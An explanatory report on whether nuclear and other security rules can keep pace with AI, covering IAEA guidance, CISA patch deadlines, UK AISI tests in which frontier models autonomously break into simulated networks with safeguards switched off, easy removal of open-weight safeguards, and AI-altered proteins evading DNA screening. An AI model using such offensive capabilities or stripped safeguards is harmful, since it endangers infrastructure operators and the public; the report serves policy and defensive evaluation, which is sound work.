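# Graded, dynamic security regulation and static checklists when AI capabilities change quickly

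## What do "graded", "dynamic" and "checklist" mean in security regulation?

Security regulation is the set of rules a state uses to make holders of dangerous material, equipment or information protect it from theft, sabotage and misuse. Nuclear operators have worked under such rules for decades. Companies that make DNA to order, government computer networks and AI developers present newer forms of the same problem. A regulator can give everyone the same list of measures. It can also require more where a successful attack would do more harm, and include a way to change its requirements as attackers become more capable.

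In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a report published in December 2025, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) argue that the abilities of the most advanced AI models change so quickly that they "cannot be responded to effectively by a static, checklist approach". They add that new measures will have to follow a graded approach, and that states will differ in both their need for these measures and their capacity to carry them out. Sarah Case Lackner is a former senior nuclear security officer at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and Zaheed Kara is an AI safety researcher. The report grew out of workshops funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

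Case Lackner and Kara make the claim in passing, in a recommendation, and do not define its terms. A static checklist is a list of security measures that an inspector checks one by one and that changes only when someone rewrites the rule. A graded approach sets the strength of protection in proportion to the harm a successful attack could cause, taking the threat into account. A requirement is dynamic if it has a built-in way to change when the threat or the technology changes.

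A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose capabilities are at or near the highest of any model at the time. Case Lackner and Kara take their definition from the Frontier Model Forum, which describes a collection of models that "will shift over time as the field progresses". An operator who tested a site's defences against the frontier models of two years ago therefore tested them against models that no longer count as frontier. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, so anyone can run or alter it. A developer who keeps a model on its own servers can build in refusals and watch for misuse, but someone with an open-weight copy can easily disable the safeguards. This is one reason Case Lackner and Kara want the nuclear side to take the lead, because a site's own defences have to hold against an attacker whose model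 has no safeguards.

### Who decides and who protects

The state is responsible for nuclear security. In the IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, a 2018 guide for governments, the state passes the laws, assesses the threat and assigns duties to public bodies, including who vets staff and who sends armed officers when an alarm goes off. The regulator (which the IAEA calls the "competent authority", and a state may have several) turns the threat assessment into requirements, then licenses, inspects and enforces. The operator runs the facility and must protect it. It designs the protection, and the regulator approves the design.

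The IAEA's guidance does not bind states. In the guidance, "should" means that states broadly agree that the measure, or an equivalent alternative, is needed. The guidance has four levels, from a short statement of objectives down to technical manuals. *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), on the second level, is the most important document for nuclear sites. It is the fifth revision of a text that specialists call INFCIRC/225.

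INFCIRC/225 is not binding in itself, but states use it to meet their obligations under the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which binds its parties. Some supplier countries also require it through bilateral agreements. While the fourth revision was current, DFAT, the Australian foreign affairs department, pointed out that certain agreements of this kind prescribe INFCIRC/225 for the material supplied under them, which gives the text legal force for that material.

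The IAEA is now revising the recommendations for the first time in more than a decade. In *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) argues that they should stay at the level of outcomes and responsibilities. Detailed methods would go into the lower-level guides, which the IAEA can update faster and adapt to different national contexts. NTI wants this flexibility because states differ widely in their legal frameworks, technical means and threats. Case Lackner and Kara's remark that needs will vary between states is widely accepted in this field.

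The IAEA also already recommends that states regularly review and update their protection as threats and technology change, and it lists a change in the threat as one reason for a review. Its written guidance therefore does not defend static checklists. If a static checklist governs a nuclear site, a national regulator either chose it or let it become outdated, and the current dispute is about how rules work in practice.

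### Attackers, accidents and the parts of risk

Security deals with deliberate acts and safety with accidents. In its glossary of both fields, the IAEA (2022) lists theft, sabotage, unauthorised access, illegal transfer and other malicious acts under security, and the radiation risks of normal operation and incidents under safety. Both aim to protect people and the environment, but their measures often differ and can conflict. For example, a door that delays an intruder may also delay staff escaping a fire.

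The difference matters a great deal for rules that have to keep pace with AI. Within days of its release, a better AI model may help someone plan the sabotage of a valve more effectively, but it does not make the valve corrode faster.

Safety and security regulation also grade controls differently. For safety, the IAEA ties the strictness of controls to both the likelihood and the consequences of losing control. For security, it defines the graded approach as measures "proportionate to the potential consequences of a malicious act", with no mention of likelihood. This is plausibly because nobody has useful statistics on attacks against plutonium stores, and an intelligent attacker may pick a site that the defender thought an unlikely target. The state's threat assessment accounts for the threat separately.

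The IAEA recommends that states manage risk by considering threat, vulnerability and consequence together. Threat is who might attack, and with what intentions and abilities. Vulnerability is the weakness they could exploit, and consequence is the harm if they succeed.

AI affects threat, vulnerability and consequence differently. Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), which reports on the same workshops, treats frontier AI mainly as something that could accelerate existing threats. For example, a model might piece together scattered public documents to reveal a plant's weak points. That would strengthen the threat and expose existing vulnerabilities, but it would not change the consequence, since two kilograms of stolen plutonium would be just as dangerous as before. A regulator who grades by consequence alone can therefore rank every site correctly and still require too little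 security at all of them once attackers improve.

### A list or a result

Rules also differ in what they ask the operator to do. Suppose that a town wants its jewellers to protect their stock at night.

Under a prescriptive approach, the regulator specifies the measures and the operator must have them. For example, the town orders a steel shutter and an alarm of a named type, and an inspector checks that both are there.

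Under a performance-based approach, the regulator specifies the result, and the operator chooses the measures and shows that they achieve it. For example, a town might require jewellers to keep burglars from reaching their stock for fifteen minutes, the time the police need to arrive. One jeweller might buy a heavier safe and another might hire a guard, but each has to show that the arrangement works, perhaps by paying a locksmith to try to break in.

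A combined approach prescribes measures for some matters and requires results for others. The town might require an alarm and staff background checks in every shop and use the fifteen-minute test for everything else. Or it might keep the test for the shops with the most valuable stock and give the small ones a list of required measures. The IAEA describes both arrangements for nuclear sites.

"Checklist" in Case Lackner and Kara's sentence is closest to the prescriptive approach. The IAEA's version of that approach is already graded, because the state sets measures for each category of nuclear material and each level of possible radiological harm. A required result can also become outdated. If the town wrote its fifteen-minute test with a crowbar in mind, a jeweller can go on passing it for years after burglars have switched to battery-powered grinders.

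### Does the rule vary with the stakes, and does it change over time?

These are separate questions, but the phrase "static, checklist approach" combines them. A regulator can answer yes or no to each, which gives four combinations.

| | Changes only when someone rewrites the rule | Has a built-in way to change |
|---|---|---|
| **Same for everyone, whatever the stakes** | An invented case: the town gives every jeweller the same list of locks and leaves it alone for twenty years | The US government's catalogue of software flaws that attackers already exploit, as agencies had to apply it from 2021 |
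| **Stricter where the harm would be greater** | The table that sorts nuclear material into categories by type and quantity | The 2026 US directive on software flaws, with the shortest deadlines for the highest risks |

A graded scheme can change little from one revision to another, as the nuclear table in INFCIRC/225 shows. Material in Category I of the table gets the strictest protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reproduces the table in its rules on nuclear exports and imports. The current text, NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*, follows the fifth revision of INFCIRC/225 and starts Category I at 2 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium, or at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. An older text of the appendix, current to November 2024, follows the first revision and has the same Category I figures. The visible changes are at the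 bottom of the table, where the newer version now excludes 15 grams of plutonium or less from Category III.

The top thresholds have not changed because the danger of a given quantity of plutonium depends on physics, which no AI model alters. That is a good reason to leave them alone. The delay in updating the American rule looks more like a fault, since the rule was still based on the first revision some thirteen years after the IAEA had published the fifth. This did little damage because the table had changed so little, but a similar delay would do more harm in a rule that depends on what attackers can currently do.

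Government computer security offers an example of the opposite, a checklist that changes all the time. In 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up a catalogue of software flaws that attackers were already using, and issued directive 22-01, which required federal civilian agencies to fix each flaw by a set date. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, agencies also had to report their progress, though CISA did not penalise those that missed a deadline. CISA calls the catalogue a "living list" in a notice carried in the security feed of Cal Poly, a Californian university.

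In early December 2026, 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, an unofficial tracker, counted 1,814 entries with due dates. Of those dates, 75 had fallen in the previous 60 days, more than one a day. The list is a checklist, since an agency works through the entries one by one, but it is not static, because CISA wrote the directive once and has been editing the list it points to ever since.

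CISA's catalogue was already partly graded by threat, because it listed only flaws that attackers were already exploiting. In June 2026, a new directive, 26-04, graded the deadlines by risk as well. Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, contrasts its risk-based timelines with "treating all vulnerabilities equally". CISA (2026) wants agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and postpone work on lesser ones. For the most serious flaws, agencies have three calendar days to repair the affected software or equipment, disable it or take it off the internet. Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, reported for Reuters that hackers' use of AI was part of the reason for the short deadline.

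CISA responded to faster attackers by keeping its list, grading the entries and shortening the deadlines. This counts against Case Lackner and Kara if they mean that checklists themselves are the problem, but not if they object only to static ones. It is less certain how far the example applies to a nuclear site. A software flaw has an identifying number and often a ready-made patch, and even without a patch an agency can unplug the machine. An operator whose perimeter turns out to be weak against a new kind of attack may have to design, license and build something, which can't be done in three days.

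## How do more capable AI models change the threat?

How far a static checklist falls behind depends on what AI models can do for an attacker and how fast that changes. For nuclear sites, the main evidence on what models can do is the judgement of specialists who met in 2025. The evidence on how fast model capabilities change is firmer, but it comes from tests on simulated computer networks.

### What the nuclear specialists concluded

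The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a non-governmental organisation, published Case Lackner and Kara's report. In July and October 2025, VCDNP and the Frontier Model Forum held two online meetings between AI industry representatives and international nuclear security experts. They also consulted people from both fields separately. VCDNP's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2025) describes a further half-day meeting on 2 December and a panel discussion with speakers from the IAEA and INTERPOL.

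The project covered only the two worst outcomes, theft of Category I material and sabotage with "unacceptable radiological consequences". Each state sets its own threshold for these consequences, which generally means harm to people outside the site. The organisers left out sites that hold only radioactive sources, as well as weaknesses in AI systems that a plant itself uses.

They also avoided weapon design. Case Lackner and Kara write that a non-state group could possibly build a crude device from already public information, and that the hard part is getting the material. Protecting the material is therefore more urgent, and AI developers can discuss it without seeing classified designs.

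VCDNP lists Kara among the December speakers as AI Safety Manager of the Forum, the AI developers' industry body, which funded the workshops. Kara's biography in the report mentions work in the AI industry but does not name the Forum. So someone who worked for the Forum co-wrote a report that assigns most of the work to the nuclear side. Case Lackner and Kara describe the research as independent and the views as their own. They also give their reasons, which readers can check against other evidence.

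The findings are expert judgement. Nobody at the meetings ran an experiment comparing plans made with an AI model to plans made with a search engine. Case Lackner and Kara describe views as "generally agreed" or as those of "some experts", without naming or counting the people who held them. The Frontier Model Forum calls its version of the findings preliminary.

Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning (which includes acquiring the skills) and execution. The experts generally agreed that AI would help most with choosing and planning, where an attacker mainly has to collect and interpret information. Operators and regulators publish a lot of it, including licence applications and environmental assessments, and the VCDNP panel named this volume as one way nuclear sites differ from other infrastructure.

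Until recently, the volume of public information gave some protection because most attackers could not have made sense of it all. Suppose a burglar wants to know how a jeweller protects the shop. The planning application, a court dispute with the alarm company and photographs from the opening night may each reveal very little, and most burglars would never find them all. A capable model could collect and compare them in minutes. The Forum similarly says that openness about nuclear sites may have carried less risk when people had to request documents and go through them by hand.

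The experts thought AI was more likely to accelerate existing threats than to create entirely new modes of attack. With AI, an attacker of modest ability might find a weak target that only a skilled team would have found before.

Some of them doubted that the newest models add much even to that. Earlier software could already sift large amounts of data, so part of the help may not be new. If so, the newest models are a poor reason for changing the rules often. But if a site's public documents together reveal a weak point, its protection needs correcting at least once, whichever generation of software can find it. Case Lackner and Kara answer that frontier AI keeps advancing and that new abilities may bring new risks. Their prediction is plausible, but the VCDNP panel accepted that nobody can accurately predict how frontier AI will develop.

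Physical access is the firmer limit, because at the highest-risk sites an attacker will probably have to get inside to complete the attack, and a language model can't remove the guards and barriers. The Forum thinks that such barriers, together with mature security systems, substantially reduce the AI-related risk to nuclear material, in contrast to biology and computer security. A model could still help someone who gets inside, for example by supporting a cyber attack or by making false messages to staff more convincing.

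### How fast AI hacking ability is growing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published the most useful figures on how quickly AI's autonomous cyber capabilities are improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains the method.

AISI has a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It then runs a model on all of them and calculates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date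 to calculate how long the horizon takes to double.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate (a factor of about 2.8) and to just over an hour and a half at the faster one (a factor of about 5.9). AISI warns that its curve describes the past and is not a forecast. Still, a regulator who had planned around the November figure would have had to replace it within three months.

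OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then beat both trends. AISI first reported on Mythos Preview in April 2026. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, a government summary from New Zealand's NCSC, repeats Anthropic's statement that the model can find flaws unknown to a program's makers and turn them into working attacks. It adds that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of them. AISI had no tasks hard enough to show where the models would start to fail, and it could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

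These numbers are rough. The longest horizons depend on a small number of models and on those six tasks, for which AISI has few human timings. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what a model could do with a larger budget. But the trend up to February does not depend on any one model, because leaving out any of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering. Two different sets of tasks are unlikely to agree so closely by accident, though both could share the weaknesses of the method.

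Self-contained tasks leave out most of what a real intrusion involves, so AISI also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and lets models attack them without human help.

| Simulated network | What the model faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network, in 32 steps | Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so |
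| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger controls and no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 |

The Mythos Preview results come from a newer version of the model than AISI first tested. The earlier version completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A regulator who watched only for new model names would have missed that improvement.

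The most recent results come from AISI's Zero Energy range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes attack paths that AISI staff had not deliberately included for the models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

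AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so a member of the public could not simply repeat them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team matters most for a nuclear site, where protection depends on detecting an intruder, delaying them and responding in time. An attack lasting fifteen hours would give such a team a long time to detect it.

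Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar pattern. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On avoiding detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it successfully attack a fully hardened target.

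A nuclear site differs from these ranges in other ways too. Operators often cut critical control systems off from outside networks, whereas AISI's two earlier ranges started with the attacker already inside. Cooling Tower most closely resembles a plant's equipment, but it had no active defenders, and no range includes fences or guards. A regulator therefore cannot use these tests to determine how likely theft or sabotage has become.

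They also don't measure the ability that worried the nuclear experts most, combining public information. In January 2026 the Forum still listed tests of dangerous nuclear-security capabilities as possible future work, and such tests are difficult to design without classified information. Regulators therefore have a growth rate for hacking, which the experts ranked lower, but none for gathering and combining information. The experts gave this ranking in 2025, before Mythos Preview and the Astra models, and they might rank hacking higher today.

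### What British officials expect

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, assesses what attackers do outside the laboratory. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, it judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks. The nuclear experts had reached much the same view using a different method.

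In its review, published in November, the NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). In ransomware attacks, criminals lock a victim's systems or data and demand payment. In its news release *Cyber chief*, the NCSC puts much of the blame on "tech on the cheap", years of underinvestment that left old weaknesses for AI to find.

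In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant. Most successful attacks still used known flaws, stolen passwords or deception, and 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four well-known ways. This fits the idea that AI speeds up existing methods, and it means that a basic list of measures, properly carried out, would still stop many attacks. However, the figures end before AISI tested the Astra models, and they do not show how many attackers used AI.

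They also give little information about the attacker the nuclear experts had in mind, a small group that wants to steal nuclear material. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in a lecture that the centre had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. States were probably behind about three-quarters of them, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. States already employ skilled hackers, so AI mainly saves them time. A small group lacks those skills, so a model could help it more. In an earlier assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC did expect AI-enabled tools to spread to a wider range of state and non-state attackers.

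Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws in their own systems. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage would move to areas where people still add something, such as insider threats and operations that combine computers with physical equipment. Both are long-standing concerns at nuclear sites, and an operator cannot fix either with a software patch.

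In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", as Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier AI had changed their risk calculations.

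### Who has to respond

Case Lackner and Kara want AI developers to share the work with nuclear regulators and operators. They ask developers to stop their models from reconstructing non-public information about a site, such as its layout, but they expect the burden to fall "disproportionately" on the regulators and operators.

The Forum argues that a developer cannot know which answers would help an attacker at a particular plant, because nuclear sites differ widely and keep their protection secret. In biology and chemistry, by comparison, it says developers can more easily pick out knowledge that is dangerous in itself. In nuclear security the danger often lies in a combination of ordinary facts about one place. A filter that blocked every such fact would also block questions from engineers, journalists and local residents.

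The other main reason is open-weight models, whose safeguards an attacker can easily disable. Some developers may also leave out safeguards, through haste, ignorance or malice.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about as well as each other on three new ranges, though neither completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro that November, and nobody can recall weights once they are published.

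This supports Case Lackner and Kara's conclusion, and it comes from a source with no stake in sparing AI developers the work. It also shows that safeguards on closed models keep the most capable models hard to misuse for some months, which the nuclear side can use to prepare. The Forum is less sure than Case Lackner and Kara about how to divide the work. It sees substantial uncertainty about which further measures sites may need and which industry is best placed to carry them out.

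Developers also know what their next model can do before anyone outside can use it, and regulators need that information. Case Lackner and Kara therefore recommend regular, informal and non-attributable meetings between the two groups. A regulator who learns of a new ability when a closed model comes out may have four to seven months before an open-weight model matches it, and few regulators revise their rules that quickly.

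## Why would a fixed list of measures fall behind?

A fixed list can fall behind because it is revised too slowly, but it can also omit the route an attacker takes, rely on a measurement that is no longer a good indicator of danger, or contain measures that each work but fail as a whole. More frequent revision helps with some of these problems but does little for others.

### Delay

The IAEA published its first recommendations on physical protection in 1972 and an expanded version, INFCIRC/225, in 1975. It revised INFCIRC/225 in 1977, 1989, 1993, 1999 and 2011, at intervals of two to twelve years. (The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), its project plan for the sixth revision, dates the fourth to 1998.)

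Work towards the sixth revision began in 2019, when the IAEA asked its member states whether they needed one. More than 100 participants from over 60 states took part in three meetings, and in late 2020 the states' guidance committee recommended a limited revision. The committee approved the project plan at the end of 2024, before any new text had been written. Under the plan, drafting can continue until February 2027, states can comment from July to October 2027, and publication is due in the second quarter of 2029. In early 2026 drafting was still under way. If the schedule holds, the new text will appear eighteen years after the last one and ten years after the review started.

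States then have to adopt each new revision of INFCIRC/225. In *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, Case Lackner points out that some agreements between states cover all future revisions, while others name a particular one. She expects states to take longer to adopt more ambitious changes, and thinks the delay could last into the next revision.

A short sum shows how much an attacker's tools could change in the meantime. If an ability doubles every d months, then over T months it doubles T/d times and grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). AISI's two estimates for AI hacking ability, a doubling every eight months and a doubling every 4.7 months, give these results:

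| Time between revisions | Growth if ability doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 5 years | 181 times | about 7,000 times |
| 15 years | about 5.9 million times | about 340 billion times |

At the slower rate, a model that starts with a 16-minute time horizon would after five years reach tasks that take an expert about 48 hours. At the faster rate, it would reach tasks that take most of a working year. After fifteen years at the faster rate (the bottom row), it would be completing tasks that take an expert tens of millions of years. No such tasks exist, so the curve cannot be extended that far. The two estimates differ by a factor of two after one year and by a factor of about 57,000 after fifteen, so a regulator cannot work out today what a site will need in 2041.

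To keep the ability from growing more than tenfold between revisions, a regulator would have to revise the list about every 16 months at the faster rate, or every 27 months at the slower one. The IAEA has revised that quickly only once, between 1975 and 1977.

The doubling time also depends on the computing budget that AISI allows. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also records faster progress with larger budgets, so the true doubling time may be shorter than 4.7 months.

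The risk to a nuclear site does not necessarily grow 5.9 times a year. Suppose a group has a 20 per cent chance of producing a workable plan and, with such a plan, a 5 per cent chance of getting past the guards. Its chance of success is 1 per cent. A perfect AI planner would raise that to 5 per cent, and further doublings would add nothing, because the group would still have to get past the guards. The risk could also rise in other ways, for instance if easier planning encouraged more groups to try.

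Risk can also rise in jumps. If breaking into a particular plant's office network takes an expert 20 hours, a model that can handle only 16-minute tasks may be of little use to the attacker. The length of task that models can handle could double several times without much effect, and then one more doubling could make the break-in possible. A regulator who saw no harm from the earlier doublings would have learned little about what the next one would do.

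The age of INFCIRC/225 also makes the IAEA's guidance look more outdated than it is. The IAEA deliberately keeps these recommendations stable and relies on other guides in the same series for the details. Between January 2011 and the 2024 project plan, it issued 29 new publications and 7 revisions in the series, and 22 of them support the recommendations directly or apply across the series. WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025) records that in 2025 the guidance committee approved a revision of the technical guide on computer security for plant control systems, to reflect AI and cloud computing.

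That arrangement works only if national regulators use the newer guides. Case Lackner says states generally see INFCIRC/225 as more authoritative than the rest of the series. But its current text, which the IAEA published in 2011, mentions "cyber attack" in only two paragraphs and never uses the term "computer security". Eight years later, attackers targeted the Kudankulam nuclear power plant in India with what NTI calls a sophisticated cyber attack. A state that had only copied the 2011 text into its regulations would have had little guidance for the operator on such an attack.

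Delay is therefore a good reason not to keep detailed technical requirements in a document that takes a decade to revise, but a weaker reason to avoid lists, since CISA edits its list of software flaws almost daily.

### What the list leaves out

An attacker who can get round the measures on a list does not have to defeat them. If a town requires jewellers to have steel shutters and alarmed doors, a burglar can rent the empty shop next door and break through the wall.

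AI makes such gaps easier to find. In AISI's Zero Energy tests, for example, models got in through paths that the staff had not deliberately included. Whoever writes the list has to anticipate every path, because an attacker needs only one.

A fixed list falls behind partly because its writers can't foresee every change in the threat. NTI argues that advances in cyber capabilities, drones and AI have changed the threat in ways people scarcely anticipated in 2011. Drones are cheap and can fly over a fence, and attackers have used them in attempted attacks on nuclear facilities in Ukraine, France and the Middle East.

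NTI's point is a little too strong for drones, though. The 2011 recommendations already have a paragraph on airborne attacks and attacks from a distance, and a state that took it seriously had reason to think about drones before they became common. General wording can cover methods that its writers never imagined, but it is harder for an inspector to check, because somebody has to decide what it requires at a particular site.

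The best test of whether a fixed list is incomplete comes from biology. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software that compares each order with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. When an order matches, the company looks more closely at it and at the customer. The software works well if a dangerous order resembles one of these known sequences.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann and colleagues tested whether DNA screening software could detect proteins of concern that had been altered with AI. The team, which included Microsoft researchers and makers of screening software, used AI protein-design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 such proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. They worked entirely on computers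 and made none of the proteins.

The programs had caught the original proteins reliably. On the altered versions, some still did fairly well, but one let most of the sequences through. The researchers told the makers privately, and several updated their programs before the paper came out. After the updates, the programs detected on average about 97 per cent of the versions that the researchers judged most likely to work like the originals, and a smaller share of those less likely to work.

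It is uncertain how dangerous the undetected 3 per cent are. The researchers used computer models to predict which versions would keep their function, and a protein that looks right on a computer may do nothing in a test tube. On the other hand, an average over a large test set does not give the chance of catching a particular attacker, who may choose an order because it is likely to get through.

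The study strongly supports the view that screening by comparison with known dangers misses new ones. It also shows that such a system can be repaired quickly. No legislature had to act, because the software could change while the duty to screen stayed the same. A law that specified the software, or listed the exact sequences to look for, would have left the weakness in place. But the repair depended on a friendly team finding the weakness first and on software makers who were willing to fix it.

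Like the original, even a good update covers only the altered versions that somebody thought to test, so the programs will need testing again when protein-design tools improve. A nuclear operator who hires a team to attack the site faces the same limit, because the team tries only the methods it can think of.

### Items that pass while the system fails

Checking items one by one can miss how they work together. Suppose a site must have a sensor on its fence, a camera covering the sensor, a vault door that resists cutting for six minutes, and guards who reach the vault within eight minutes of a call. An intruder needs three minutes to get from the fence to the door and six more to cut through it, nine in all. If staff call the guards as soon as the sensor goes off, the guards arrive with at least a minute to spare.

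Suppose wind sets off the sensor several times a night, so the staff have learned to check the camera before they call the guards. The check takes two minutes. The guards now arrive after ten minutes, when the intruder is already inside, yet the sensor, camera, door and guards would each still pass an inspection.

A fixed list can also overlook weaknesses that its measures share. If two alarms each have a one in ten chance of missing an intruder, and they fail for unrelated reasons, only one intruder in a hundred gets past both. But if both alarms report through the same computer network, someone who breaks into the network may be able to silence them together. The second alarm adds no protection against that person, although a list would count it as an extra measure. Better AI hacking tools make this failure more likely because they make it easier to break into the network.

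The current IAEA recommendations allow a similar mistake. Their two paragraphs on cyber attack cover computer systems used for physical protection, nuclear safety and nuclear material accounting. Lackner considers this too narrow, because plants now use digital systems throughout, including on the business side. An operator could secure every system listed in those paragraphs and still keep detailed drawings of the site on a poorly protected office server. She would prefer the recommendations to address computer security throughout, because a separate section might make it look optional.

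A fixed list can also miss problems among the people who provide security. In 2017 a guard at the Nevada National Security Site, a US government nuclear facility, reported sexual harassment, sexual assault during training, and reprisals for speaking out. NTI argues that guards who attack one another cannot trust each other enough to defeat an intruder. An inspector whose checklist covered guard numbers, weapons and training certificates would have had nowhere to record the problem.

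Insiders exploit the same gaps. NTI says that insiders were involved in nearly every documented case of nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. An insider has a valid pass, knows the procedures and may have passed every background check, so the fence and the gate can work perfectly and still let that person in.

These examples have little to do with AI, and most would be just as serious if the list were updated every week. They are the strongest reason to doubt any list of components. The obvious remedy is to test the whole arrangement, for example with a mock attack from the fence to the vault. A regulator can add this test to the list, where it can fail even when every other item passes.

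### Stand-ins that drift

Regulators often cannot measure danger directly, so they measure something that usually accompanies it. This proxy can work well for years and then stop indicating danger, while the rule still uses it.

In nuclear security, for example, the IAEA's recommendations allow a state to protect some intensely radioactive fuel less strictly than its uranium or plutonium content would otherwise require. Specialists called such fuel "self-protecting" because the radiation was expected to disable or deter a thief. The radiation level was thus a stand-in for how hard the fuel was to steal. It was less reliable against attackers who were willing to die, even though the fuel was as radioactive as ever. The IAEA lists the changing terrorist threat, and the resulting doubts about self-protection, among the reasons for the 2011 revision.

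AI laws also use a stand-in, training compute, to decide which models may be powerful enough to need special rules. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It was a sensible choice when the EU drafted its AI Act, because most of the computing went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and more of it fairly reliably produced a more capable model. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written by the research group Epoch AI with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, also points to practical advantages. A developer roughly knows the figure before training starts, an auditor can check it afterwards, and regulators can compare it between companies.

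The EU and California chose different thresholds and different ways to change them. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher |
| What counts | All computing meant to improve the model before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes |
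| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, but the developer can argue otherwise | The model is a "frontier model" by definition |
| Below the threshold | The European Commission can still designate a model because of its capabilities or reach | The law has no equivalent route |
| How the number changes | The Commission can amend it by a delegated act, to which the European Parliament or the Council can object | The legislature has to amend the law; a state department must send it recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027 |

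Both laws therefore allow for the threshold becoming outdated. In the EU, an official body can correct it without reopening the whole Act, and in the meantime can apply the rules to a dangerous model that the threshold misses. In California, a state department sends a yearly reminder to review the threshold but cannot change it.

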